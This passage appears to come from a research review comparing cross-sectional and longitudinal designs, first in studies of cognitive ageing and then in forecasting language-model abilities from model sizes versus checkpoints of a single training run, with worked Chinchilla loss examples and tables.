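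The size of the practice effect matters for a long-running dispute about when mental abilities start to decline. Longitudinal studies often find that people under about 60 improve on mental tests, whereas cross-sections show many abilities falling from early adulthood. Schaie argued that the cross-sections mostly reflect cohort differences. Salthouse, in *Aging Cognition Unconfounded by Prior Test Experience* (2014), tested whether practice could explain the disagreement instead. He compared people born in the same years who took a test for the first time in different years, so that they differed in age but not in cohort or practice. In the Seattle data, for example, he could compare 25-year-olds tested in 1984 with different people tested at age 32 in 1991.

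These comparisons closely resembled the cross-sectional results in the Seattle data, a Swedish project and Salthouse's own project in Virginia. If cohort effects explained the dispute, the comparisons should have matched the longitudinal results instead. Most abilities other than vocabulary declined with age, and in all three data sets the estimated loss of memory in the mid-sixties was between 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations a year.

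Salthouse's method works only if the people who volunteer in different years start out equally able. He could check and adjust for this only in Virginia, where participants also took tests with national norms. The method also doesn't remove period effects. But it casts doubt on using longitudinal results as the standard for judging cross-sectional ones. Salthouse still insists that nothing can replace longitudinal data for studying how individuals differ in the way they change.

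### When the two designs agree

In the notation above, the cross-sectional and longitudinal slopes are equal when *p* + *c* = 0. This holds when there are no cohort or period effects, which is how Stones (2019) states the requirement in *Age Differences, Age Changes, and Generalizability in Marathon Running by Master Athletes*. It also holds when the two effects cancel. If *p* is 1 and *c* is −1, both designs give a slope of *a* + 1, which is the change people undergo but isn't the effect of ageing. For the slopes to match, the people who survive and take part must also be similar at every age.

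Stones examined 1,793 of the fastest marathon times by runners over 40. A model that separated a runner's age on entering the rankings from the years since then fitted the times better than one that used only current age. This was true even though record lists might be expected to avoid the usual problems, since they contain only outstanding performances at every age. The result suggests that entering the rankings five years older does not have quite the same effect as running for five more years.

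Relations between two measures are more demanding than the average of a single measure, as the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 using ergodicity, a concept from physics. If a process is ergodic, studying many people once gives the same statistics as studying one person many times. Hamaker and Schuurman explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025) that this requires everyone's process to have the same statistical properties, including the same average over time (homogeneity), and these properties to stay constant (stationarity). *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates how strict these conditions are. If smoking were ergodic, then in a population where 20% of people smoke, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

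Hamaker and Schuurman conclude that developmental processes cannot be ergodic, because they change over time by definition. A cross-section can still trace average development correctly under the weaker condition that everyone follows the same curve with age, whatever their year of birth. If people follow different curves, the average may be correct and yet describe nobody. For example, if each person declines abruptly but at a different age, the average will decline smoothly.

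When people differ in their usual levels, a relation seen across people can even reverse within individuals. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) define in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* as an association in a population that runs the opposite way within its subgroups. They find it most likely when researchers use data about one level, such as groups, to draw conclusions about another, such as individuals. Hamaker and Schuurman give the example of drinking and anxiety, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for three people on two evenings.

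| Person | First evening | Second evening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 drinks, anxiety 4 | 2 drinks, anxiety 2 |
| B | 2 drinks, anxiety 6 | 4 drinks, anxiety 4 |
| C | 4 drinks, anxiety 8 | 6 drinks, anxiety 6 |

All three are less anxious on the evening when they drink more, by one point per drink. But on either evening, the people who drink more are more anxious than the others, also by one point per drink. A survey on a single evening would show the right size for the relation but the wrong direction, because C is both a heavier drinker and a more anxious person than A.

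Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent and Divergent Brain–Cognition Development*, found a similar pattern in 2,949 children who had brain scans and mental tests two years apart. At the first visit, children with stronger connections within the brain's visual networks tended to do better on the Little Man Task. Over the two years, though, the children whose visual connections weakened most tended to improve most. In another network, which helps direct attention, the two relations had the same direction. The evidence from following the children over time is weaker, because a change between two noisy scans is noisier than either scan, and changes in the brain predicted improvement on only one of the eight mental measures.

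Reversals also occur outside brain research. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples. More fearful people were also more avoidant, but a small portion of people became less avoidant when they felt more fear.

### Three studies that used both designs

Several large studies have tested people of many ages and later retested some of them, so researchers can compare the two methods on the same population. Much of this evidence comes from UK Biobank, which recruited about half a million British adults between 2006 and 2010.

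In *Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank* (2019), Cornelis, Wang and colleagues studied the mental test results of 473,623 participants aged 38 to 73. Up to 26,005 retook at least one test, on average about five years later. At the start, older groups did worse on tests of memory, attention and speed, while reasoning held up until the early sixties. Among those who came back, average scores on three of the four repeated tests generally improved at the first follow-up. Cornelis and colleagues concluded that decline before 65 is small, and that cohort effects may explain much of the difference between age groups.

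They also report that differences with age in reaction time and visual memory were 8 to 12 times as large in the cross-section as in the longitudinal data. This ratio is misleading because it divides a total difference by a yearly rate. At the first test, the oldest group, with an average age of 67, took 91 milliseconds longer to react than the youngest, with an average age of 42. During the follow-up, the oldest group slowed by about 7.5 milliseconds per year more than the youngest. Dividing 91 by 7.5 gives 12, but the 91 milliseconds are spread over 25 years of age. That is less than 4 milliseconds per year, which is smaller than the longitudinal figure.

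The improved averages are better evidence that people declined less than the cross-section suggests, but practice explains some of the improvement. The researchers compared returning participants with people taking the tests for the first time, and estimated that practice had raised scores by up to about 10% in reasoning and 18% in remembering to carry out an earlier instruction. They also discuss Whitehall II, a study that followed about 7,400 people aged 45 to 70 for ten years. Its cross-sectional comparison greatly overstated the decline in women but not in men, which the Whitehall researchers attributed to differences in education between cohorts.

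Studies of brain scans found an error in the other direction. Di Biase, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping human brain charts cross-sectionally and longitudinally*, studied about 2,800 UK Biobank participants who were scanned twice and were aged 47 to 80 at the first scan. Using only the first scans, they charted the typical brain at each age, like a growth chart for children's height, and calculated the yearly change from the chart's slope. They then compared this with the change they measured between each person's two scans. The chart understated the change on all four measures, by up to 26% for grey matter volume and up to 44% for the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

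Cohort effects seem unlikely to explain the bias, because Di Biase and colleagues also found it in several thousand children who were all between 9 and 11 at their first scan. They suspect that the cause is measurement error or effects tied to the time of measurement. The chart also predicted individual changes poorly. Grey matter volume and cortical thickness fall with age on average, but volume rose in 34% of the older participants and thickness in 42%. Some of these increases must reflect noise in the scans. Compared with assuming no change, the chart reduced the error in predicting a person's second scan by 18% for cortical surface area, but by only 2% for cortical thickness.

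The broadest comparison covers 31 traits, from reaction time and blood pressure to coffee drinking. In *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects*, Schoeler, Wiegrebe and colleagues (2026) estimated how each trait varied with age across up to 498,845 UK Biobank participants at their first visit, and how it changed within up to 99,459 who returned, on average 11 years later. The cross-sectional estimates explained about 71% of the variance in the longitudinal ones, a correlation of 0.84. Yet for seven traits the two estimates had opposite signs. Smoking and alcohol use appeared to rise with age in the cross-section, but the people followed over time cut down on both. The number of medications people took rose in both analyses, but about three times as fast in the cross-section.

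Schoeler and colleagues attribute 90.8% of the variance in the gaps between the designs to cohort effects, 2.8% to selective participation and 0.9% to curved age trends. Much of the first figure follows from the arithmetic of age and date. If a model includes age and birth year but not the date, its estimated effect of birth year is *p* + *c*, which is also the gap between the two slopes. The result suggests that selection and curvature matter little here, but it cannot show that cohort effects cause the gaps, because the researchers assumed that period effects were negligible. In support of this assumption, they found nearly the same results after excluding everyone followed up during or after the pandemic. That makes one large shock an unlikely cause, but a slow change in habits among people of all ages could still have contributed.

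The two designs agreed less well about how a gene's influence changes with age. For 57 genetic variants that Schoeler and colleagues singled out, the designs gave the same direction of change in 84% of cases, but the correlation between their estimates of its size was only 0.51.

A researcher who had only the cross-section would therefore have been roughly right about most of the 31 traits, but could not have told from it which ones were wrong. A standard correction would not have helped, because the cross-section made the rise in medication look too steep and the thinning of the cortex look too slow. Applying this to AI models first requires deciding what corresponds to year of birth and calendar date when the "individuals" are models of different sizes and their "age" is an amount of training.

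## When a comparison of sizes would describe a single run

A model's score on a test depends on at least five things about the model. Call the score *Q* and write

*Q* = *F*(*N*, *D*, *s*, *r*, ω)

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model has seen so far. The schedule position *s* is the fraction of the planned run completed, so *s* = *D*/*T*, where *T* is the planned number of tokens. *r* is the recipe and ω is the seed. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, write loss as a function of only tokens, parameters and seed, which is enough because the models they compare share a recipe.

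Within a run, *N*, *T*, *r* and ω stay fixed while *D* and *s* grow in proportion. In a cross-size comparison every model is finished, so *s* is always 1. *N* changes from model to model, and so does *D* if the developer gives larger models more text. Random factors also differ between models, since models of different sizes can't start from the same parameters. The finished largest model is the only point certain to lie on both the cross-size curve and that model's training trajectory.

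The slopes of the two curves also differ. Suppose a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 times the compute then has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the tokens. Within a single run, the number of parameters is fixed, so 100 times the compute means 100 times the tokens. Let *n* be the improvement from 1% more parameters and *d* the improvement from 1% more tokens. Ignoring the schedule, the improvement from 1% more compute is about (*n* + *d*)/2 along the cross-size curve and *d* within the run, so the slopes are equal only if *n* = *d*.

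The same condition holds when a developer has divided compute optimally between size and data. If tokens helped more than parameters, a smaller model trained for longer would have done better with the same compute. Qiu and colleagues derive this balance for loss. In a family of models planned this way, the cross-size curve has roughly the same slope as a single run near its end. Earlier in the run, the large model has seen few tokens for its size, so extra tokens help it more than extra parameters would, and its loss falls faster than along the cross-size curve.

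### What has to be true

A set of finished models can stand in for the stages of one large run if the following premises hold:

1. The smaller models share the large run's recipe, including any post-training that the ability depends on.
2. A model's place in its schedule has no effect on its score, or an effect of known size.
3. A known rule matches each smaller model to a moment in the large run.
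4. At that moment the large model resembles the smaller one in the ability of interest, and not only in the measure behind the rule.
5. The smaller models get far enough to cover the part of the run in question.
6. Seeds cause much smaller differences than size does.
7. Every model took the same test under the same conditions, and nobody chose the models by their results.

At some point in its training, a large model will nearly always match a small model's score. If it starts at chance, ends above the small model and improves without sudden jumps, it must pass through that score. The match could come early or late in the run, and two models that match on one test may differ on another. Researchers usually match models by compute or by loss, and whether either rule works for a given ability has to be tested.

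Not every forecast needs all seven premises. Predicting the finished large model only requires comparing it with finished small models, so the schedule doesn't matter and no small model has to be matched to a moment in the run. Predicting when an ability will appear does require that match, expressed in tokens. So does predicting whether the ability will appear gradually or suddenly, because a mistaken matching rule stretches some parts of the horizontal axis and squeezes others, which can make a gradual rise look abrupt. This distortion doesn't change the order in which abilities appear, as long as the rule never places a weaker small model after a stronger one.

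The models being compared must follow very nearly the same recipe. Choshen and colleagues found that the constants in the loss formula often differ dramatically between model families. They also mention that Pythia's developers released a second version of its 6.9-billion-parameter model after fixing inconsistencies in the code, and that the two versions' losses differ by 40%. When they took the constants for size from earlier work and used OPT models of up to 8.7 billion parameters to predict the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model, their prediction was off by 37%.

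Even the number of parameters, *N*, can be counted in more than one way. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on how loss depends on scale, then refitted formulas for this relationship to several sets of models. On one set, leaving the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of the count changed the result substantially, and the gap widened at larger scales. Any rule that matches models by *N*, or by compute calculated from it, therefore depends on which parameters are counted.

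### The terms of ageing research applied to training

Most of the hazards in studies of ageing have a counterpart in training.

| Research on ageing | Training of models |
|---|---|
| Age | Tokens seen |
| Cohort | Recipe |
| Period | Date and method of evaluation |
| Survivorship | Which models developers release, and which runs researchers keep |
| Practice | Test questions, or close relatives of them, in the training data |

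Differences in training recipe most closely match cohort effects. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had different recipes, much as people born decades apart had different schooling. Period effects arise when evaluators change the tools, prompts or time limit between one model's test and the next. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low- and high-elicitation scores is a period effect.

Developers may publish only the models that turned out well, and researchers add to this survivorship bias when they exclude some of the published runs. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, reanalysed DataDecide, a public suite of small models, after removing the smallest models and any run whose record covered less than 88% of its training. They had sensible reasons, but their results describe only the runs they kept.

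Evaluation leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so researchers can test a checkpoint repeatedly without giving it practice. Training data can give it practice, however. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most language models now finish their training on questions from the training sets of popular benchmarks, or on specially chosen mathematics, code or instructions. If a developer adds such material only near the end, the finished small models have had this practice but a checkpoint from the middle of the large model's run has not. Using the small models to estimate the large model's abilities in mid-run would then overstate them.

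The worst problem in ageing research is that age always equals date minus year of birth, which makes the effects of the three hard to separate. Evaluators of models mostly avoid this problem because they can give the same test on the same day to saved checkpoints from any recipe, with any number of tokens. But schedule position equals tokens seen divided by the run's total tokens (*s* = *D*/*T*). Within one run *T* is fixed, so tokens seen and schedule position rise together, and the scores alone can't separate their effects. Evaluators can separate them by training a model of the same size again with a different *T*.

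Model size has no place in the table because, unlike a person's age, it doesn't increase over time. A model with one billion parameters never turns into one with 70 billion by seeing more text. Comparing finished models to learn how a large one developed is more like measuring adults of different heights to learn how a tall adult grew. The tall adult was once as short as the shortest in the sample, but was a child at the time and differed from a short adult in much besides height. A cross-size comparison can therefore fail even under conditions where comparing people of different ages would correctly show how people age on average.

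Model developers have a large advantage over researchers who study ageing, because they can choose a model's training recipe, while nobody can choose when a person is born. The part of DataDecide that Bu and colleagues kept has models of ten sizes, from 10 million to one billion parameters, trained on each of 25 datasets. With such a suite, researchers can vary the dataset at a fixed size, or the size on a fixed dataset, and measure an effect that researchers who study ageing must often make assumptions about. Outsiders who can only test released models are in much the same position as those who study ageing.

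### An example with the Chinchilla formula

The loss formula shows how far the two curves can diverge even when the recipe never changes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to the final losses of more than 400 models, then tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants give

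*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

They interpret 1.69 as the unpredictability of text itself. The middle term is the extra loss that a perfectly trained model with *N* parameters would still have, and the last is the loss added by stopping after *D* tokens. More data shrinks only the last term, so the loss of a model of a given size can't go below 1.69 plus the middle term.

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens uses 5.9 × 10²¹ operations and reaches a loss of about 2.18. A forecaster using the curve of loss against compute across model sizes would expect a 70-billion-parameter model to reach the same loss with the same compute. That much compute would train the larger model on 14 billion tokens, or 1% of a run like Chinchilla's. The formula gives a loss of about 2.37 at that point. The larger model would reach 2.18 only after about 52 billion tokens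 and 2.2 × 10²² operations, which is 3.7 times the smaller model's compute.

Whether that error matters depends on the use of the forecast. Fifty-two billion tokens is less than 4% of the run. If the whole run took 100 days at a steady pace, the forecaster would have expected the model to reach the 7-billion-parameter level after one day, and it would have taken just under four. A developer who plans to test once a week would hardly notice the difference. But a developer who has set a limit in operations, and infers from the smaller model what a checkpoint at that limit can do, would be wrong by a factor of 3.7.

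The floors cause a bigger problem. A model with one billion parameters can never get below a loss of about 2.04, however much text it trains on. The 70-billion-parameter run passes that level at about 230 billion tokens, 16% of the way through, and ends near 1.94. No one-billion-parameter model can match its loss during the remaining 84% of the run.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The formula has no term for the schedule, and a checkpoint early in a long run would probably have a higher loss than the formula predicts. The example also applies the formula outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The largest models in the fit had a little over 16 billion parameters, and after 52 billion tokens the larger model would have seen only 0.74 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the formula worked badly for runs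 with extremely little data for their size, five of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of those models had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. Both problems suggest that the real crossing would come later than 52 billion tokens.

The constants are themselves in doubt. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 usable data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again, obtaining

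*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

They trace the difference to two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting procedure stopped too early, as a lead author confirmed, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The paper also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The table shows the example worked through with all three sets of constants.

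| Quantity | Published constants | Before rounding | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the 7-billion model after 140 billion tokens | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Tokens for the 70-billion model to match it | 52 billion | 47 billion | 41 billion |
| Compute used, relative to the 7-billion model | 3.7 times | 3.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Floor for a model with one billion parameters | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
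| Tokens for the 70-billion model to pass that floor | 230 billion | 139 billion | 40 billion |

The refit changes the matching point only slightly, but it changes the floor much more. The smallest model's range covers less than 3% of the large run under the refit, compared with 16% under the published constants. So even when a formula describes the data well, it can remain very uncertain how much of a run small models can represent.

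The refit also supports the argument about slopes. It implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is the best division of compute, and the two curves have almost the same slope at the end of the 70-billion-parameter run on 1.4 trillion tokens, which used that ratio. Earlier in the run, when the large model passes the 7-billion-parameter model's final loss, doubling its compute would lower its loss by about 0.06, compared with about 0.04 for doubling compute along the cross-size curve from the smaller model.

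All three versions assume that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount in a model of any size. Hoffmann and colleagues adopted this assumption on theoretical grounds, and newer results cast doubt on it. *Skaling* (2026) combines their exponents with an older type of formula in which the benefit of data depends on model size. On one full set of runs, this cut the error by about two thirds when extrapolating to larger models and by more than half when extrapolating to more tokens, though it helped little with the most distant predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the losses of larger runs poorly, and worse as the gap in compute widens. If the benefit of data depends on model size, the effect of extra tokens on small models does not reliably predict their effect on large ones.

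### Loss curves that coincide

Researchers can also use small models to study a large run by comparing whole runs at the same fraction of completion, rather than matching a finished small model to a moment in the large run. Qiu and colleagues trained models with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on small images turned into tokens. They subtracted the part of each loss that no model could remove, then divided the remainder by its value at the end of the run. After rescaling, the curves for different sizes nearly matched. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less late in training than those from runs of a single size with different random seeds.

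A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let ρ be the ratio of the data term to the size term at the end of training. If the learning rate is constant, the rescaled loss after a fraction *x* of the run is

(1 + ρ*x*^(−β)) / (1 + ρ)

*N* appears only through ρ. When each model gets the amount of data that makes the best use of its compute, ρ equals α/β at every size, so *N* drops out. With the refitted exponents, every model's removable loss is about 1.64 times its final value a tenth of the way through the run. If larger models get disproportionately more data, ρ changes with size and the curves separate. Qiu and colleagues saw this in the chess models when they made data grow faster with model size than the compute-optimal rate.

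Bergsma and colleagues found the same alignment in more realistic models, with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves aligned only when the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, schedule shape, and optimizer timescale, which is the share of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and in optimizer timescale, and their curves do not align. Smaller models in a family can therefore be a poor guide to how the largest one changes during training, even if they share much of its training recipe.

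The most ambitious test comes from Bu and colleagues, who combine a forecast of the final loss with the common curve:

loss at fraction *x* = (1 − Φ(*x*)) × *L*₀ + Φ(*x*) × final loss

Φ is the common curve, which falls to 1 at the end of training, and *L*₀ is a constant fitted to the family. They applied this to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 80 billion are active for each token. They estimated the curve from the runs of five much smaller models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 recorded checkpoints, and the final loss from a formula Microsoft had published. The forecast was off by 0.34% on average across the other 92 checkpoints, and never by more than 0.68%, although it extended over about 130 times the compute of the small models.

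This is strong evidence that a comparison of sizes can describe a run, but the test used the small models' trajectories as well as their final scores, which alone would have given the endpoint but not the curve. The MAI-Base-2 record also lacks roughly the first fifth of the run, so the test leaves out the steep early stretch where the run matches smaller models in the Chinchilla example.

Bu and colleagues' conditions come close to making the premises about recipe and schedule concrete. The conditions fix the tokens per parameter, the optimizer and the shape of the schedule, and adjust the learning rate to the length of the run by a fixed rule. They also require sufficiently large models, for example at least two billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The derivation needs one other quantity to be nearly the same at every scale, which Bu and colleagues call an assumption about the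 family, not something the theory guarantees.

They extended the method to ordinary benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which models choose a sensible ending for a passage, and found common curves there too, with a few exceptions. As with model ladders, the method works only for tests on which small models do better than chance.

A common curve also describes only how a run should go. While training a model with 1.8 billion parameters, Bergsma and colleagues saw its loss drift away from the family's curve and traced this to a numerical fault. Comparing the run with the curve exposed the problem well before the raw loss began to rise, but nobody could have predicted the fault from the other sizes.

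### One size with several token budgets

Some experiments fit neither comparison neatly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size four times, with planned training lengths that differed by a factor of up to 16. The four models of each size have the same *N* and recipe, and each has completed its schedule, so only *D* and the seed change. In ageing terms, each set of four is a cross-section because every point is a separate model, but it doesn't compare sizes.

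A series of finished models of the same size, each trained on a different number of tokens, is the best substitute for a within-run trajectory that finished models can provide. It avoids the limits that smaller models' size places on their performance, and it doesn't require converting parameters into an equivalent number of tokens. The two kinds of series still differ in their learning-rate schedules. A model that finished training at 70 billion tokens and a checkpoint taken at 70 billion tokens of a 140-billion-token run have the same parameter count, token count and recipe, so any difference beyond chance must come from their positions in the schedule. Bergsma and colleagues note that with a constant learning rate, every step of a run is also the endpoint of a shorter run. In that case, the finished models and the checkpoints should agree.

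Their experiments also show that models of the same size can follow different paths. As the training budget grew for models of 111 million and 610 million parameters, with the optimizer timescale fixed, the rescaled loss fell earlier and then stayed flat for longer. Models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens per parameter had more similar curves than models of one size trained with different budgets.

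### Models that grow

A small model is sometimes an earlier stage of a large one. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes LightningLM, which started with about 2 billion parameters and grew in stages to 5, 9 and finally 120 billion. At each stage, Shravan enlarged the trained model and continued training from its existing parameters. The first enlargement added specialised sub-networks called experts, of which only a few are active for each token. The next increased the number of layers from 8 to 20, and the last raised the number of experts in each layer from 20 to 460.

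A comparison of the four sizes follows one model, so it is longitudinal even though *N* changes. The 9-billion-parameter model is an earlier stage of the larger model, so there is no need to match it to a point in the larger model's history. A series of scores is a trajectory when each model inherits its parameters from the one before.

Sharing a history does not make the stages' scores comparable, however. Training loss at the end of the four stages was 3.29, 2.24, 2.05 and 1.78, but Shravan changed the mixture of data along the way and warns that these levels are not directly comparable. In the last stage, ordinary pretraining brought the loss only to about 2.40, above the smaller model's 2.05. The loss reached 1.78 after a switch to questions and answers, with only the answer tokens counted. Shravan reports no benchmark scores that could settle how much the model's abilities improved at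 each step.

These stages also wouldn't show how an ordinary model with 120 billion parameters develops, since such a model has all its parameters from the first token. Still, growing a model from a smaller one is fairly common. Shravan mentions Qwen1.5-MoE, which grew out of a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters, and SOLAR, whose developers duplicated layers to take a model from 7 to 10.7 billion. The scores of such a model and its parent aren't independent, which matters to an analyst who plots them together. The model's training compute is the sum of 6 × *N* × *D* over the stages, because *N*, the number of active parameters, changes between them.

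## Whether equal compute or equal loss makes models comparable

Matching a small finished model to a checkpoint from a large run requires a quantity that can be compared between them. Training compute is the most convenient, because anyone who knows a run's parameter and token counts can calculate it. Pretraining loss requires access to the model but is closer to what the model has learned. Either measure is useful only if models with the same value also have roughly the same ability at the task in question.

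### Equal compute

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models that share an architecture, mostly with one or four billion parameters. The suite allows a direct test of matching by compute. The models compared here were pretrained on educational web pages, then each trained on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical text. They were then fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and finally trained on further problems by reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues trained every model to the end of its learning-rate schedule, so unfinished schedules can't explain any differences.

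Pretraining a model with one billion parameters on 320 billion tokens takes the same compute as pretraining one with four billion parameters on 80 billion tokens, about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. The table gives average percentages of problems solved on two mathematics tests. In the columns for majority answers, each model answered each problem sixteen times, and only its most common answer counted.

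| Parameters and pretraining tokens | One answer, fine-tuned | One answer, after reinforcement learning | Majority answer, fine-tuned | Majority answer, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 320 billion tokens | 14.1 | 20.1 | 16.1 | 25.0 |
| 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 11.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| 1 billion, 80 billion tokens | 12.1 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| 1 billion, 160 billion tokens | 12.8 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 22.5 |
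| 4 billion, 160 billion tokens | 22.0 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

At equal pretraining compute, the smaller model did better in every column, and slightly better on four tests outside mathematics. The larger model did worse even though it used about 40% more compute in total. Its total was higher because a model four times the size needs four times as much compute to process the extra 50 billion tokens. When both models had 160 billion tokens of pretraining, however, the larger one did far better.

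Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size helps only once pretraining reaches saturation, which they place at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Their figures don't fit this well, since the larger model was already ahead at 40 tokens per parameter. The larger model's run on 80 billion tokens may instead have gone badly. That model scored below the one-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, and its single-answer score after fine-tuning nearly doubled when its tokens doubled. Because each row of the table covers only one model, we can't tell whether the gap came from size or from a poor run. In either case, a forecaster who knew only the compute of the first two models would have had no reason to expect a gap between them.

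The effect of compute also depends on the training text. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens, with and without the mathematical stage. The stage raised the share of problems the model solved on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school mathematics questions, from 6% to 21%. Another 160 billion tokens of general web text, more than three times as much as the mathematical stage used, raised the fine-tuned model's average mathematics score only from 12.8% to 14.1%. However, scores on general language tests fell as the mathematical stage grew longer.

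### The case for loss

The strongest argument for pooling models of different sizes is that pretraining loss already contains everything relevant about size, data and progress through the run. In the notation used earlier, *N*, *D*, *s* and ω would affect the score *Q* only through the loss *L*, so that

*Q* = *g*(*L*)

with a single curve *g* for each recipe. A finished small model and an early checkpoint of a large one would then have the same expected score whenever their losses were equal. A forecaster could use small models to find the loss at which an ability appears, then predict when the large run would reach that loss. The second step is already feasible in some families, as Bu and colleagues showed with MAI-Base-2.

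Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide the best evidence that equal loss makes models comparable. They trained models of seven sizes, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Their 12 tests included trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematics problems. In the first experiment, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss for each test, the points from all three models fell on the same curve.

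On eight tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, the mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a loss of 2.2, so it would begin to improve earlier in its training run.

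Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own complete schedule. The finished models again fell largely on common curves. This matters for comparing model sizes with training runs, because the first experiment used only checkpoints. But none of the 28 models rose clearly above chance on the four harder tests. Those tests most resemble a dangerous capability that small models lack, and the evidence that they have a shared curve comes from only three training runs.

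Du and colleagues limit their claim to models that share a data corpus, tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and architecture. They warn that losses of models trained on different corpora are not directly comparable, so the figure of 2.2 can't be assumed to hold for another model family. They checked the general pattern on LLaMA, a Meta family trained on a different corpus, by reading losses and scores from published graphs. Most of the LLaMA points lay on a single curve, though that curve can differ from those of other families. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, was an exception. During about the first tenth of its training, it did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused this. If the difference was real, it occurred in the part of the run for which a forecaster would most want to use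 small models.

The correlation between loss and score can also be strong when models of different sizes score differently at the same loss. Du and colleagues report correlations of −0.994 on HellaSwag and between −0.83 and −0.90 on the four harder tests. Suppose two models each improve steadily by 50 points as their loss falls, and one always scores seven points higher than the other at equal loss. The correlation for the pooled checkpoints would still be about −0.97. Even a correlation of −0.994 would allow a constant gap of about three points. The coinciding curves are therefore better evidence than the correlations, though they rule out large effects of size more convincingly than small ones.

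Results from OPT support the same view. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* compared checkpoints of six model sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Perplexity predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks well, regardless of model size. The larger models had also mostly stopped improving on the tokens where a 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after a tenth of its training.

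Researchers in the same study also looked for passages to which small models give higher probability than large ones do. They tried corrupted text and wrong answers, but larger models predicted even random tokens better. They found such passages by generating text from the difference between the predictions of a small and a large model. Perplexity on this text followed overall perplexity less closely than perplexity on the other texts they generated did. Models with equal average loss can therefore make different predictions on unusual text, at least when somebody searches for such text.

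Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, relied on the assumption that models with equal loss perform similarly. They wanted to use models that still performed at chance to predict when an ability would appear, and they mention help with biological weapons and malicious software agents among their reasons. Fine-tuning a weak model on a task lets it exceed chance at a higher loss than it otherwise would. They measured how that loss changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This method needs models with many different losses. They found that OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters performed similarly at equal loss, even after fine-tuning, so they used checkpoints from a single run instead of training each model separately.

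Snell and colleagues' predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss on four standard tests, often much closer. They report successful predictions up to four times the compute ahead in some cases. But loss falls so slowly that an error of 0.1 can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the Chinchilla example, with the refitted constants, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes more than three times the compute within the large run and about six times along the cross-size curve. A forecast can therefore be accurate in units of loss and still leave it unclear when an ability will appear.

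### Models that differ at equal loss

Du and colleagues themselves explain why loss need not determine performance. The probability a model gives to a correct answer depends on its loss on that answer, but pretraining loss is an average over the whole corpus. If the corpus contains nothing like the question, success also depends on how the model generalises, which may vary with model size.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for such differences in models trained on artificial text. They generated the text from a random grammar, from a simple statistical process with hidden states, and from an OPT model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Most of the models learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Because the researchers knew the process behind each text, they knew the true probability of every missing word and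 could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models of various sizes until the loss was close to this minimum, a condition they call the saturation regime.

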